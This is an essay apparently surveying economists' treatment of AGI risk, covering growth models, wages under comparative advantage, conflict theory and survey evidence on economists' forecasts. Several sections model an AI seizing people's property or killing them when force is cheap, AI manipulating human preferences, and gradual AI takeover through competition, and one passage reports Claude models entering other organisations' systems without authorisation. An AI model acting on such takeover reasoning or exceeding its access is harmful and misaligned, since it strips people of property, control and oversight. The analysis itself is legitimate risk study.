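One reply to Byrnes is that good economists don't confuse AGI with an ordinary machine. A commenter on his post quoted Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes had criticised, as saying that AI is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher productivity, and that none of these defines it well. Another commenter defended the division into labour and capital as a useful simplification. Both replies are fair, and they suggest that economists can drop the division when it stops helping.

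### A market that never settles

Byrnes had explained his complaint about equilibrium in more detail that January, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. It combines two lessons that economists have learned from history. When the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but they recover because people find new things to do. When demand for a product grows, its price may rise for a while, but it falls as manufacturers expand and get better at making it. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so the first lesson implies that its price will stay high, while the second implies that its price will fall very low.

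Byrnes argues that neither price could last. If AI workers earn much more than they cost, companies will build more of them, and if they become cheap, entrepreneurs, including AIs, will find new uses for them. Supply and demand therefore both keep growing, each in response to the other.

Whether this process stops depends on whether the earnings of an extra AI worker fall faster than its cost as companies add more of them. Suppose an AI worker lasts a year, costs 10,000 dollars and earns 20,000, and that experience cuts the cost by 20 percent each time the number of AI workers doubles. If the earnings of an extra worker fall by 30 percent with each doubling, because the best uses run out, companies will stop expanding when there are about 37 times as many AI workers as at the start. If earnings fall by only 10 percent, each doubling makes the next one more profitable. Byrnes expects something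 like the second case, with the world economy growing by far more than 100 percent a year. He cites cyanobacteria, which can double in a day using sunlight and common materials, as evidence that very fast copying is possible.

A commenter correctly objected that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing. Economists often study such dynamic equilibria, and some of their growth models with full automation even produce the explosion that Byrnes describes. Byrnes was using "equilibrium" more loosely, to mean that the system comes to rest, which no principle of economics requires.

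The more serious disagreement is over what would slow the expansion. The same commenter expected shortages of chips and electricity, and thought that redesigning production would take many steps that have to happen in sequence. Large organisations also become harder to coordinate. Byrnes replied that AIs would design around shortages, since the human brain shows that intelligence doesn't need rare materials, and that if one firm became bloated, others would undercut it. His reply is convincing about the final limits but less so about the first few years, when a new chip factory would still take time to build.

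Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* for a different limit on growth, which is how much work people can check, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. This limit holds only if firms wait for the checks, and a firm losing to a less careful rival may not wait.

### What GDP would miss

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what an economy produces. Byrnes thinks AI could make the world unrecognisable without raising GDP growth very much. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a technology that becomes very cheap gets little weight. Suppose people always spend 2 percent of their income on some service, and AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, so they use a thousand times as much. If nothing else changes, measured GDP rises by only about 15 percent. Over ten years, that adds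 1.4 percentage points to yearly growth. GDP also leaves out unpaid housework and free resources such as Wikipedia.

The best reply is that an AI able to transform the world would have to transform many industries, and that change would appear in real GDP. This is probably right for AGI as Byrnes defines it, which can run any kind of company. His example works best for a narrower AI, or for a world in which regulation keeps AI out of most industries.

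GDP could also mislead in the opposite direction. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is nearly 14 times as large after ten years. But if most of the new output is chips and factories, and people's consumption falls from 70 percent of GDP to 3 percent, they consume 41 percent less than they did at the start. If AIs owned wealth and spent it on their own projects, statisticians would also have to decide whether to count that spending as consumption.

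None of this undermines the models of growth and extinction, which measure welfare by people's consumption and survival. GDP does not include survival, so a lab that exposed everyone to a 10 percent risk of extinction would not lower GDP unless the extinction happened.

### Trade without a living wage

Many economists expect people to keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Each side does the work in which it gives up least, and both gain from exchange. Suppose an AI and a person can do two jobs:

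| | Reports written per hour | Designs checked per hour | Reports given up to check one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is 100 times better at writing and 10 times better at checking. Even so, if they trade two reports for each design checked, the person can spend an hour checking two designs and receive four reports, instead of writing one. The AI gives up four reports to have the two designs checked, but checking them itself would take as long as writing ten. Both sides gain, and they would still gain if the AI were a million times better at everything.

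But this argument leaves out how much the person earns. The AI gives up five reports per design only because its hours are limited. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that an AI's owner can run another copy instead, so the relevant cost is that of the copy. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would eventually cost well under 10 cents an hour. At 10 cents an hour, a copy checks designs for half a cent each, so nobody will pay a person who checks two an hour more than 1 cent an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in checking, since writing would pay only a tenth of a cent an hour. But if a day's food and rent cost 5 dollars, the person would have to work 500 hours to pay for them.

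The owner would pay even that wage only if hiring people cost nothing. If explaining an hour's work to a person takes 2 cents' worth of an AI's time, the owner won't hire them. The essay compares people in this position to five-year-olds, who can do some useful things but whom hardly anyone would employ in a modern economy.

The wage depends on how scarce computing power is. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) finds that as computing power expands, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, meaning what those resources could earn elsewhere. In the example, an hour of human checking saves a tenth of an hour of AI time. If that AI could otherwise earn 50 dollars an hour, the person could earn 5 dollars an hour. If AI becomes so plentiful that an extra hour of it is worth only 10 cents, the person could earn 1 cent. Wages therefore depend on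 the same contest between supply and demand that Byrnes describes.

Restrepo also finds that some work not essential to growth may remain exclusively human. Commenters on the two posts suggested notaries, jurors, chess players and artists' models as examples. Byrnes replied that if people could only sell things to each other, their collective wealth would shrink as they bought what AIs made. They would need income from property, welfare payments or charity.

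Property also matters for a more basic reason, which is that the economic argument that nobody loses from trade assumes anyone can refuse to trade and live on what they produce themselves. A person without land, tools or energy can't do that. If AI firms bid up the price of land, someone who depends on wages can end up worse off even though every exchange they make is voluntary.

### When taking pays better than trading

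Finally, Byrnes complains that economists teach students that trade is better than isolation, but seldom that people with enough power can sometimes gain even more by killing others and taking their property. He thinks anyone who knows the history of colonialism would ask who will hold power after AGI, but that economics students learn to think of AGI as a machine and stop asking.

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at UCLA, criticised his own profession for the same omission in 1993. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he wrote that people can make a living by producing things for exchange or by taking what others have produced. He noted that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" don't appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, which trained generations of economists. He considered taking just as economic as producing, because it involves scarce resources, rational choices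 and an equilibrium between rivals.

The usual model of conflict needs only one new ingredient, a formula for who gets what. If two sides spend a and b on force, the first side gets a share a/(a + b) of whatever they are fighting over. Each side keeps adding force until a little more would cost as much as it wins. Suppose people and an AI contest property worth 1, and each unit of force costs the AI k times what it costs people. After paying for the struggle, they are left with

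$$\text{People: }\left(\frac{k}{1+k}\right)^2\qquad\qquad \text{AI: }\left(\frac{1}{1+k}\right)^2$$

For property worth 100 that now belongs to people, this gives:

| Cost of force to the AI, compared with people | People's net gain | AI's net gain | Spent on the struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A tenth | 0.8 | 83 | 17 |
| A hundredth | 0.01 | 98 | 2 |

Suppose the AI could gain 40 by trading peacefully with the owners. It would rather trade than fight an equal, but once force costs it less than about 58 percent of what it costs people, it does better by taking their property. People's skills and the gains from trade are the same in both cases. Conflict between equals is so wasteful that both sides have a reason to avoid it, but this protects people less as the fight becomes more one-sided.

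Power can matter even if the two sides don't fight. In the second row, they could agree not to fight and split the 17 units they save. People would then keep about 9 of their original 100, in what would look like a voluntary settlement. Hirshleifer makes the general point that every bargain is shaped by the conflict that would follow if it failed.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) show in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that insecure property can reverse the standard case for free trade. In their model, two groups in one country compete for land that produces oil. If the world price of oil is higher than the home price, opening the border makes the land more valuable, so the groups divert more workers from production to fighting over it. By their formulas, if half the land is insecure and people spend half their income on oil, the world price must be about 2.8 times the home price before exporting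 oil makes the country better off. AI could have a similar effect by making land, energy and chips more valuable.

They also compare the costs of conflict with the costs economists usually teach. Trade barriers are currently estimated to cost between 0.01 and 0.2 percent of GDP, while the world spent about 2.3 percent of GDP on its armed forces in 2023. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, call imperfect property rights a significant departure from the traditional approach, but the models they review use ordinary optimisation and game theory. Byrnes is therefore right about what most economics courses emphasise, but wrong if he means that economists have no tools for the problem.

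Economists can use conflict theory to work out what follows if an AI has its own goals and enough power to pursue them, but not whether it would want to take people's property. Another commenter asked Byrnes why an AI that people had built to help them would suddenly turn against them. The answer depends on how engineers train the AI and whether its goals stay under control.

### When people lose influence

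The welfare calculations in earlier sections depend on two further assumptions. Economists generally take people's preferences as given and let each person judge what is good for them. They also assume that the people whose welfare counts can make a government or a market respond to their welfare. Both assumptions could fail gradually, without any AI breaking the law or using force.

*Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* compares adults dealing with a much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents. Parents can change what a child wants, sometimes by pressure but often just by explaining consequences or introducing something new. The child also knows much less about the world and would be easy to cheat. Laws protect children for these reasons, and nobody studies the economy of young children as if they were independent consumers.

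If an AI can change what people want, a welfare formula may rate almost any outcome as an improvement. In Jones's utility function with γ at 2, a person with today's consumption has a utility of 7 − 1, or 6. Suppose an AI halves their consumption, which doubles the subtracted term to 2, but persuades them to value life itself more, which raises the constant from 7 to 9. Their utility rises to 7 by their new preferences but falls to 5 by their original ones. Economists can calculate both numbers, but they need a moral argument to choose between them.

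The same problem affects the value of a statistical life. If talking to AI systems every day made millions of people less worried about AI, their willingness to pay for AI safety would fall, and a cost-benefit analysis would justify less spending on it, even though the danger was the same.

The best reply is that preferences have never been entirely fixed. Advertisers, churches and schools try to shape them, and economists such as Gary Becker have modelled how families pass them on. A commenter on the essay added that liberal societies already restrict addictive products without generally treating adults as children. Similar protections might work for AI as long as the people writing the rules can still recognise manipulation.

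People could also lose power through ordinary competition. Growiec gives the example of a firm that has automated everything except its chief executive. That person is the slowest part of the firm, so a rival that automates the job too can drive the firm out of business. If AI makes every decision in every surviving firm, Growiec argues, full automation amounts to an AI takeover. Nobody has to intend this result, because each firm is only trying to survive.

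Such a loss of influence could look like success because people would still be getting richer. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of the world's wealth, or control it without legally owning it, and that this wealth grows by 20 percent a year while wealth under human control grows by 5 percent. After 34 years people are more than five times richer, but AIs control about half of all wealth. After 69 years people are 29 times richer and control 1 percent. Almost none of what the economy produces is then for people, and their ability to keep their remaining wealth depends on institutions that no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

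Growiec fears that political rights could also decline. Democracy and the welfare state spread as demand for skilled human labour grew, and he thinks these gains could reverse if that demand disappeared. The timing is only weak evidence that the demand caused the gains, since much else changed over the same period. But a government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens than one that depended on their work.

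The models of growth and extinction leave out this danger because their survival term stays at 1 as long as people are alive. But a permanent loss of control over the future would count as an existential risk even if nobody died. It would also weaken the case for running a dangerous AI. In Jones's first model, an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction is worth starting. If people received only half of the growth, the government should never start it, just as it shouldn't if the yearly risk were 2 percent.

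### Axioms, habits and forecasts

Very few of these assumptions are essential to economics. The closest to an axiom is that people's own preferences measure their welfare. Economists can model how preferences change, but once an AI can choose those preferences, standard welfare economics has no neutral way to judge whether people are better off. This is the deepest problem on the list, although Byrnes's post doesn't include it.

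The assumption that property is secure is a modelling habit, and it fits poorly with self-interest, which most economists do treat as a basic principle. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that conflict follows directly from self-interest. A model in which selfish agents never consider taking others' property assumes policing that is perfect and free. The split between labour and capital, the use of GDP to measure progress and the assumption that all owners and consumers are human are also habits, and economists have already built models without some of them. Comparative advantage is a theorem, so better AI can't make it false, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of wages.

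Other objections depend mostly on a forecast. Growth won't explode if AI still needs people for some essential tasks, and wages needn't collapse if computing power remains scarce. Someone who expects those limits to last can keep using the old models without making an economic error. The worries about preferences and power depend less on full AGI. A very persuasive AI that couldn't run a factory could still distort what people say they want, and an AI that made weapons much cheaper for its owner could make property less secure.

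*Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* warns against combining many such assumptions. If an analysis depends on ten of them and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that they are independent and that a mistake in any one would overturn the result. The warning also applies to pessimists such as Byrnes, whose forecast requires AI that is cheap to copy, able to do everything, driven by its own aims and stronger than the people who might stop it, although some of these would make the others more likely.

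## Why have economists paid the risk so little attention?

Economists could have studied extinction from AI much earlier, since expected utility, the value of a statistical life and patent-race models were all available by the 1980s. Naudé cites a 2020 survey of economists' work on AI by Trammell and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. They found that this work had mainly concerned the labour market, and that the risk of existential catastrophe from AI had received "little direct attention". Economists and their critics disagree about the reason.

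### Did the worriers lack a model?

Tyler Cowen blamed the people raising the alarm. On the podcast EconTalk in May 2023, he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him comparing AI risk with Covid-19 and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models and decide whether to believe them. He said that 20 years of serious discussion about AI risk had produced no such model.

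Taken literally, Cowen's claim was wrong. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled an AI race ten years earlier, and Aschenbrenner had a model of growth and existential risk by 2019. But they assumed the danger instead of modelling how an AI would kill anyone, so neither model was quite what Cowen wanted.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post for sceptical economists, takes up Cowen's challenge. It starts with a textbook market in which consumers bring goods to trade. One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others before trading begins and take their goods. There is always an equilibrium in which it does so, and no other equilibrium leaves it better off. The blogger admits that this feels almost like cheating, and says that people worried about AI had mostly ignored Cowen because the point seemed too obvious to need a model.

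The blogger also concedes that the model doesn't show whether an AI could kill everyone. Suppose the AI owns 10 percent of all goods and trade would make it as well off as owning 20 percent. A successful attack would give it everything, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If twice as many goods are worth twice as much to it, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. The post in effect assumes that the chance is 100 percent. People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about that chance, or about whether the AI would have such goals, and the market model can't be used to settle either question.

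The papers of 2024 to 2026 answer more of Cowen's challenge by explaining why firms race, when they would stop and how much risk a society should accept. Researchers can test some of the claims about behaviour, as Fernández Domingos and Han did with their online race. But the papers still assume the probability of disaster, or the formula that produces it, as with Jones's yearly hazards and Gan's 75 percent. Growiec and Prettner come closer to describing a process by setting out four steps that could lead to extinction, but they call the probabilities highly uncertain. In the earlier example, their formula gave about an 11 percent chance of doom. Lowering only the chance of misaligned goals from 20 percent to 2 percent reduces the result to 5 percent, while raising it to 80 percent increases the result to 33 percent.

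Epidemic models also depend heavily on their inputs. If each infected person initially infects 2.5 others and nobody changes their behaviour, a simple model predicts that about 89 percent of people will catch the disease. But epidemiologists can estimate the 2.5 from case counts within weeks. Economists have no comparable observations of AI takeovers, so they still can't test their models against data, which is part of what Cowen challenged them to do.

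A tested mathematical model may be too much to ask for with this kind of risk. Governments plan for war between great powers without a tested model of how it would start. The lack of models is also a weak excuse for economists, because building models is a large part of their job. Nordhaus built his own model of climate and growth instead of waiting for climate scientists to provide one.

The new papers don't seem to have ended Cowen's doubts. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that in September 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answered that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia.

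### Do economists expect less from AI?

Economists might ignore the danger because they don't expect AI to become very powerful. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

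Respondents judged how likely three levels of AI were by 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists answered:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2025–29 |
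|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% |

The economists took powerful AI seriously, giving moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61 percent, close to the AI experts' 62 percent. The two groups differed more about how it would affect growth. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. Both figures are far below the 20 to 30 percent that Growiec and Prettner think full automation could bring. An economist who accepted the probabilities in the table but expected 30 percent growth after rapid progress would have a probability-weighted forecast of about 6 percent.

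Karger and colleagues also broke down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent of it is each economist's own uncertainty, and 16 percent is disagreement among economists. Nearly all of that disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI will improve. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, had argued the opposite in 2025.

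In their written answers, economists pointed out that electricity and cars took decades to raise productivity, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

These results come from a small, self-selected group. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. Just two economists in the final sample had been recruited as well-known figures, a category that includes Nobel laureates. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data shown next to the questions.

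Even if the survey is right about what economists expect, their low expectations for AI progress don't explain why they neglect extinction. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, as the economists said, and would carry a 5 percent risk of extinction, the overall risk is 0.7 percent. By the earlier estimate based on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, removing that risk would be worth about $8 trillion to Americans. If rapid progress carried only a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, doing so would still be worth about $160 billion. An economist who sees nothing to study here must believe that AI better than people at most tasks would be almost perfectly safe, or that nothing can be done about the risk.

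The survey can't show how many economists believe either of these things, because its questions were about growth, work, inequality and similar outcomes. Existential risk came up only in the written answers, as something that might reduce GDP. Median forecasts wouldn't reflect it either, since someone who saw a 9 percent chance of extinction could still give a median growth forecast of 3.5 percent.

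About 56 percent of the economists surveyed supported a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure. Most of this sample, then, did not think faster AI was too dangerous to subsidise. None of the six policies in the survey was a safety rule. Two of the study's co-authors, Halperin and Trammell, have written about extinction risk, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The study was about the economy, and a safety rule may have seemed off the subject.

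### What the profession rewards

In his Australian Treasury lecture, named after the economist Lyndhurst Giblin, Leigh blamed economists' habits of thought. He said their standard tools suit small changes, risks with a price and outcomes within a familiar range. He contrasted this approach with that of Giblin's generation, who gave advice on urgent problems without waiting for perfect data.

This is one economist's view of his own profession, and it fits some of the evidence. For example, economists infer the value of a statistical life from small risks. But they have also studied enormous risks, as Weitzman and Nordhaus did in their dispute about catastrophic climate change. Those two had temperature records and ice cores to argue over, so a shortage of data may have kept economists away from AI more than any dislike of large risks did.

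Growiec has a harsher explanation, based on his own attempts to publish. In a forum comment, he wrote that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups" and that editors prefer not to take risks. Economists who make small changes to established models therefore get published much more easily. By his account, journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to referees. When one did, a referee objected that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support.

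That account comes from a disappointed author, and rejection is common in economics. If editors reject half of all papers without review, an average paper has less than a 1 percent chance of seven such rejections in a row. If they reject 80 percent, the chance is 21 percent. The March 2025 version of the paper also had faults unrelated to its subject, including an impossible result and an implausibly high value of life.

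Despite its subject, the paper eventually appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, according to Growiec's list of publications. Another journal had already published Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), and Jones published his growth model the same year. Journals seem to have delayed this work but not stopped it. The delay probably matters most to young economists, who need publications to get a permanent job and can't risk spending years on a paper that editors may not want.

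Like Cowen, the referee wanted evidence for a probability that nobody can measure directly. A journal that applied this standard strictly could publish papers about AI and wages but almost none about AI and extinction, however large the danger was.

Growiec also thinks that most economists' view of the world allows only for gradual change, not major disruption. The survey partly supports him. When asked to imagine AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist predicted slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973. But economists were much less sure of their forecasts in this scenario. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, with a 20 percent chance that growth would fall outside it.

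### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Some scholars have judged the danger remote. Naudé wrote in November 2022 that existential risk from AI was still science fiction, though he thought economists should study it anyway, as philosophers had. He argued that AI systems operate in what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds", where a decision-maker can list every possible outcome in advance, as in a board game. A system confined to such a world has little opportunity to do harm outside it.

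This was a fair description of a chess program, but companies now let AI agents act on the internet. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI operates in a small world. Naudé's advice has held up better than his forecast. Six months before Cowen's podcast, he urged economists to model a collapse in growth caused by AI and to develop better tools for fat-tailed risks.

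In a more recent argument for doubt, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. Many economists in the survey gave the same reason for expecting modest growth. The argument is persuasive about jobs and output, because a hospital or a bank can take years to reorganise its work. It is less persuasive about an AI that escapes from a laboratory, because its effects wouldn't depend on anyone adopting it. Even though they expect slow change, Kapoor and his co-authors want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

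Other economists worry more about what governments would do in the name of safety. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted a summary of his view that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The same year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen objected to the word "extinction" and predicted the warning would cause a backlash.

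John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a similar case against regulation in July 2026. He was glad that no policymaker had steered the development of the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Both examples concern lost growth, which a later government can at least partly recover by repealing bad rules. They don't help much in assessing a danger that would leave no government to change course. But the statement Cochrane was responding to didn't mention any such danger.

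### More attention, mostly to jobs

Economists now study transformative AI much more openly than they did in 2020. In 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates much of the profession's new work in the United States, issued a research agenda on the subject by Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. The NBER also issued the survey by Karger and colleagues as a working paper.

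In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the statement that Cochrane attacked. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at almost 2,000. The signatories include Cowen, Acemoglu and, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

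The statement is only four sentences long, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) notes. It warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. The only risk it names is "large-scale job displacement", with no mention of extinction, loss of control or accidents.

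That omission may reflect what a very mixed group was willing to say in public rather than a belief that extinction is impossible. Axios attributes the broad support to the statement's vagueness, and a sentence about extinction would probably have lost it some signatures, perhaps including Cowen's. But the signatories' own comments had a similar emphasis. Acemoglu called the pursuit of AGI an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and Agrawal warned that AI might concentrate wealth.

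The statement also fits Leigh's and Growiec's explanations better than the idea that economists ignore extinction because they expect little from AI. Economists who say that AI could outdo the Industrial Revolution within a decade have still turned to the part of the problem for which they already have data, models and journals.

The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls leading economists. Its Forum's column *AI Risks*, published in September 2026, similarly moves from extinction to financial risks. It opens with current and former Anthropic employees who believed that AI might wipe out humanity. Its writer, Duncan Weldon, then says that there are plenty of other AI risks, whether or not one takes that one seriously, and discusses overvalued shares and circular financing. He compares the AI boom to the railway and internet booms, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI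 investment will rise from 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028.

Weldon was writing for a series on financial markets, so the choice of subject isn't surprising. A crash could also do serious damage. If it cost the United States 5 percent of a year's GDP, the loss would be about $1.6 trillion. By the same cautious valuation as before, a 1-in-750 chance of extinction ten years from now would cost Americans as much.
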